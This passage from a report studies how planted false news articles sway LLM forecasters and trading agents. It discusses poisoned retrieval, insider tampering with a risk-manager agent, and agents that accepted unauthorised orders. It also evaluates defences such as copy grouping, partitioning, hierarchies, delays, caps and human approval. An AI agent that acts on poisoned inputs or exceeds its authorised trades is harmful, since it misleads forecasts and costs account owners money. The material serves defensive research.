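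Planted content also makes genuine news weaker evidence. If attackers double the number of false bankruptcy reports, the likelihood ratio of any such report drops from 20 to about 10. The probability of bankruptcy is then 9% after one report and only 50% after two independent reports.

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources whose errors follow a bell curve: k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.67. In the bankruptcy example, they would give a probability of about 60%, far from both 17% and 99.9%.

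### How models count copies

Copies are common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles closely matched an article from another outlet. The paper treats this as a lower bound because its sample left out most of the archive. In a labelled sample, the matches were mostly agency stories, syndicated pieces, and articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

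The same researchers tested how copies of a report affect a model's judgment, using false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three came from one agency story lowered this only to 82%. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, accepted none of the false claims but also rejected all the true ones. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note, so it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

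Newer models can follow a counting rule exactly, but the rule may be wrong for the evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case. When the reports from a source were independent, this discarded useful evidence, and the models' typical error grew from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. An operator therefore needs to know how the reports depend on one another before telling a model how to count them.

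Software can do some of that work by grouping reports that copy one another and showing the model one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting invented claims into real news articles. One program searched for matching text and missed every article that a language model had reworded. A second test measured how many of the names, figures and quotations in a report were new.

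| How the false reports were related | Lies phi4 accepted, all reports shown | Lies accepted, one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Separate sources working together | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints overstates how well the defence works, because the researchers had used the same text-matching method to find those reprints. The other tests are fairer. The defence also lowered the share of true claims that the models accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which relies more on repetition.

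The method fails worst when sources agree on a lie but write their own stories. It also detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had adapted from a shared source, so several newspapers working from one press release can still look like independent sources. Metales and colleagues suggest also using agency credits, ownership records and publication times to identify shared origins.

The operator can group copies after retrieval, without controlling the search index. Simply requiring two independent groups before accepting a claim has a bigger downside. In the same test, that rule blocked half the true claims, because the researchers had assumed that half of them had only one source. It still accepted 99% of the lies from sources working together.

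*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a simulation in which forecasts that treated reports from one source as independent got rapidly worse as the number of reports grew. Because the simulation imposed the dependence between reports, it shows how this mistake affects forecasts, but not how often real models make it.

### Splitting the archive

Partitioned retrieval is meant to stop one article from reaching every forecast. Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight separate parts and ran one forecast on each. The system then reported the median, which for eight forecasts is the average of the fourth and fifth when they are ranked by value.

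Suppose every forecast is 20% without false news and 90% with it. If planted articles reach three of the eight parts, the median is still 20%. If they reach four, it rises to 55%, and if they reach five, it is 90%. In this example, news that reaches only a minority of the parts has no effect on the median, whether the news is false or true.

In Zhang and Stadie's test, partitioning confined a single planted article to one part instead of letting it appear in every run, which cut the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. Four articles that told the same invented story in different ways raised the rate to 38%. Lu and Zhang saw the same weakness in a version that made one forecast per document. One planted article reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, and five reversed 52%. There were about seven forecasts in total, so those based on the five false articles were usually the majority.

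Lu and Zhang recommend that systems report more uncertainty when forecasts disagree in this way, instead of committing to the median. For example, an operator could refuse to act when half the forecasts are 20% and half are 90%. Lu and Zhang did not test this, and an attacker who only wants to make the system useless would achieve that by causing a refusal.

Zhang and Stadie ran the filter inside each part of a partitioned system because the two defences compensate for each other's weaknesses. Many invented articles can outvote the genuine ones in a partitioned system, but the filter removes nearly all the invented ones. The filter often misses a genuine article that has been altered, but partitioning ensures that a single altered article reaches few of the parts.

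| Planted articles | Reversal rate, partitioning only | Reversal rate, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, told in different ways | 38% | 11% |
| 4 altered versions of a genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered versions | 19% | 14% |
| 16 altered versions | 26% | 18% |

About 9% of opposing forecasts reversed between runs even without an attack, so the combination stopped four articles of either kind. Sixteen altered articles got past it, by a rule the researchers had set in advance, but the 18% reversal rate was still far below the 74% to 82% that a single invented article caused in an undefended forecaster that read it. The test also had only 42 questions, so it is more accurate to say that the defence weakened than that it collapsed.

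The combination had drawbacks even when nobody attacked. It changed 29% of decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 9%. The filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls instead of one, 40 of them to check passages. A fund that makes a few important forecasts a day could afford that many calls, but a free search assistant with billions of users probably could not.

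Partitioning also requires control of the search index. A bank can partition its own licensed news archive, but a forecaster that searches the open web through somebody else's search engine is limited to the other defence, the filter. Zhang and Stadie suggest that such a forecaster could instead keep its agents from sharing sources, for example by assigning each agent different publishers, but nobody has tested this.

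They also suggest using warnings that existing systems already produce. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervising model noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, but it overruled the agents in only 10 of 300 runs. A rule that gave less weight to single-source events would need no extra model calls and no control of the index. It is unknown how much genuine news such a rule would miss.

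### Committees of agents

When a trading system uses several agents, the way they communicate greatly affects how often false news changes its decision. Wang and Saxena passed the same false items through different structures, using eight stocks and 200 attacked runs for each structure. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. The rate dropped to 9% in a hierarchy where three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. It was 74% when three analysts discussed the news over two rounds before the trader acted.

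In the hierarchy, the false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run. But the aggregator compared it with the other analysts' assessments and passed the trader a cautious summary, and the trader usually took no action. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until the trader saw three of them agree and mistook repetition of a single story for independent confirmation.

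Those figures use the single agent's normal decisions as the baseline. When each structure is compared with its own normal decisions, the rate is 10% for the hierarchy and 84% for the debate, so debate may make the problem worse.

Some of the hierarchy's protection could come from ignoring dramatic news of any kind. Wang and Saxena found that it traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news, but this is weak evidence because both traded only one of the eight stocks. They did not test whether the hierarchy would act on a true report of a chief executive's arrest, so the loss of useful speed or coverage that comes with the 9% rate is unknown.

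Na and colleagues tested what an insider could do by tampering with the input of the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision in their system. The attack succeeded on more than 95% of the days when it could have changed the outcome. Majority voting protected their teams only while the compromised agents were in the minority. An outside publisher has no such access, but a system that lets one agent make the final decision should still check that decision.

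Any operator can arrange its agents in a hierarchy, even without control of the search index. The extra model calls take time, which matters much more for a trade on breaking news than for a forecast of next month's inflation.

### Waiting before acting

Delay is the only one of these defences that gets stronger without further effort by the operator. In the earlier example, a report of a company's bankruptcy raised the probability from 1% to 17%. If the company were really bankrupt, there might be only a 5% chance that no other outlet would cover it within a day. If the report were false, there would almost certainly be no other coverage. A day without other coverage therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which cancels the report's ratio of 20 and returns the probability to 1%.

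Waiting half an hour before trading would often be enough to protect an agent from a market hoax. In all six market episodes from 2008 to 2026 compared earlier, a correction or deletion came within 24 minutes. But an agent that waits that long gives up most of the profit from trading on genuine news.

An operator can delay its response without controlling the index, and can choose how long to wait for each decision. For example, an outbreak monitor can raise a low-level alert immediately, but officials can wait for laboratory results before closing a border.

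### Limiting the size of a trade

A position cap limits the damage when the agent believes a false story. Wang and Saxena propose that larger trades should require stronger evidence. If their test agent could use at most 5% of its $20,000 buying power on the basis of an unconfirmed report, its order would be $1,000 instead of more than $16,000.

The cap also shrinks the profit from a true report by the same proportion until the report is confirmed. It doesn't change how often a false story succeeds, and a thousand capped agents could still place $1 million of orders in the same direction. Wang and Saxena built a sample defence in which the cap depends on a score for how trustworthy the news is, but they report no results for it.

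Software outside the model has to enforce the cap. In a study that Ren and colleagues summarise, an agent with no separate controls accepted all 36 unauthorised orders, and an agent with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. A separate program that checked each order rejected all 36 and approved all eight legitimate ones. This protects against an agent that exceeds its authority, but every check would still pass an authorised sale prompted by a false headline. Brokers and account owners can set limits that apply whatever the agent reads.

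### Asking a person

Human confirmation works only if the person checks something besides the agent's explanation. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, 95% of the simple forecaster's explanations gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened. Someone who reads such an explanation sees a confident summary of what looks like news. A routine warning doesn't help much, as Bloomberg's journalists found with the false Vinci release.

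A more useful approval screen would show the original article, its publisher, its age and whether any independent outlet has reported the same event. Confirmation would still take minutes and require someone to be available, so an agent that trades overnight would have to wait or skip the trade. Any operator can require approval, and the delay is usually worth accepting for large, rare decisions. None of the studies of trading agents and forecasters described here measured how many false reports a human approver would catch.

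### Stopping the market

Exchanges can halt trading in a share, but a halt usually comes after the first fall. In 2008, Nasdaq stopped trading in United Airlines seven minutes after the price reached its low. A halt gives people time to read a denial before they sell, but it also prevents honest investors from trading.

A broker could act more narrowly by suspending only its customers' AI agents when many of them trade on the same new report. European rules already require investment firms that use trading algorithms to have order controls, real-time monitoring and a way to shut the algorithms down, according to Ren and colleagues. Deciding when to suspend agents is difficult because genuine bad news also makes many of them sell at once. Suspending them then would leave their owners holding shares that are falling for a good reason. Individual owners can switch off only their own agents.

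### Keeping records

Records help an operator find the cause of a bad decision and undo what followed, but they do not prevent the first bad decision. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: the inputs with their sources and times, the agent's reasoning, the link between that reasoning and the order, the version and settings of the model, and any human approval. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three of the five.

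To test whether a particular article caused a decision, a reviewer can run the agent many times with the article and many times without it, then compare how often it makes that decision. A single run of each is not enough, because models can decide differently on identical inputs. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated the same decision only 50% to 96% of the time.

An operator that relies on web search should save the text it received as well as the address, because the publisher may later change or delete the page. This takes storage space but barely slows the system, and it loses no coverage, so every operator can do it. But the law may not require it. American rules require brokers to keep electronic records that nobody can alter unnoticed, but according to Ren and colleagues, the rules don't make clear whether an agent's prompts and retrieved articles count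 as such records. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.
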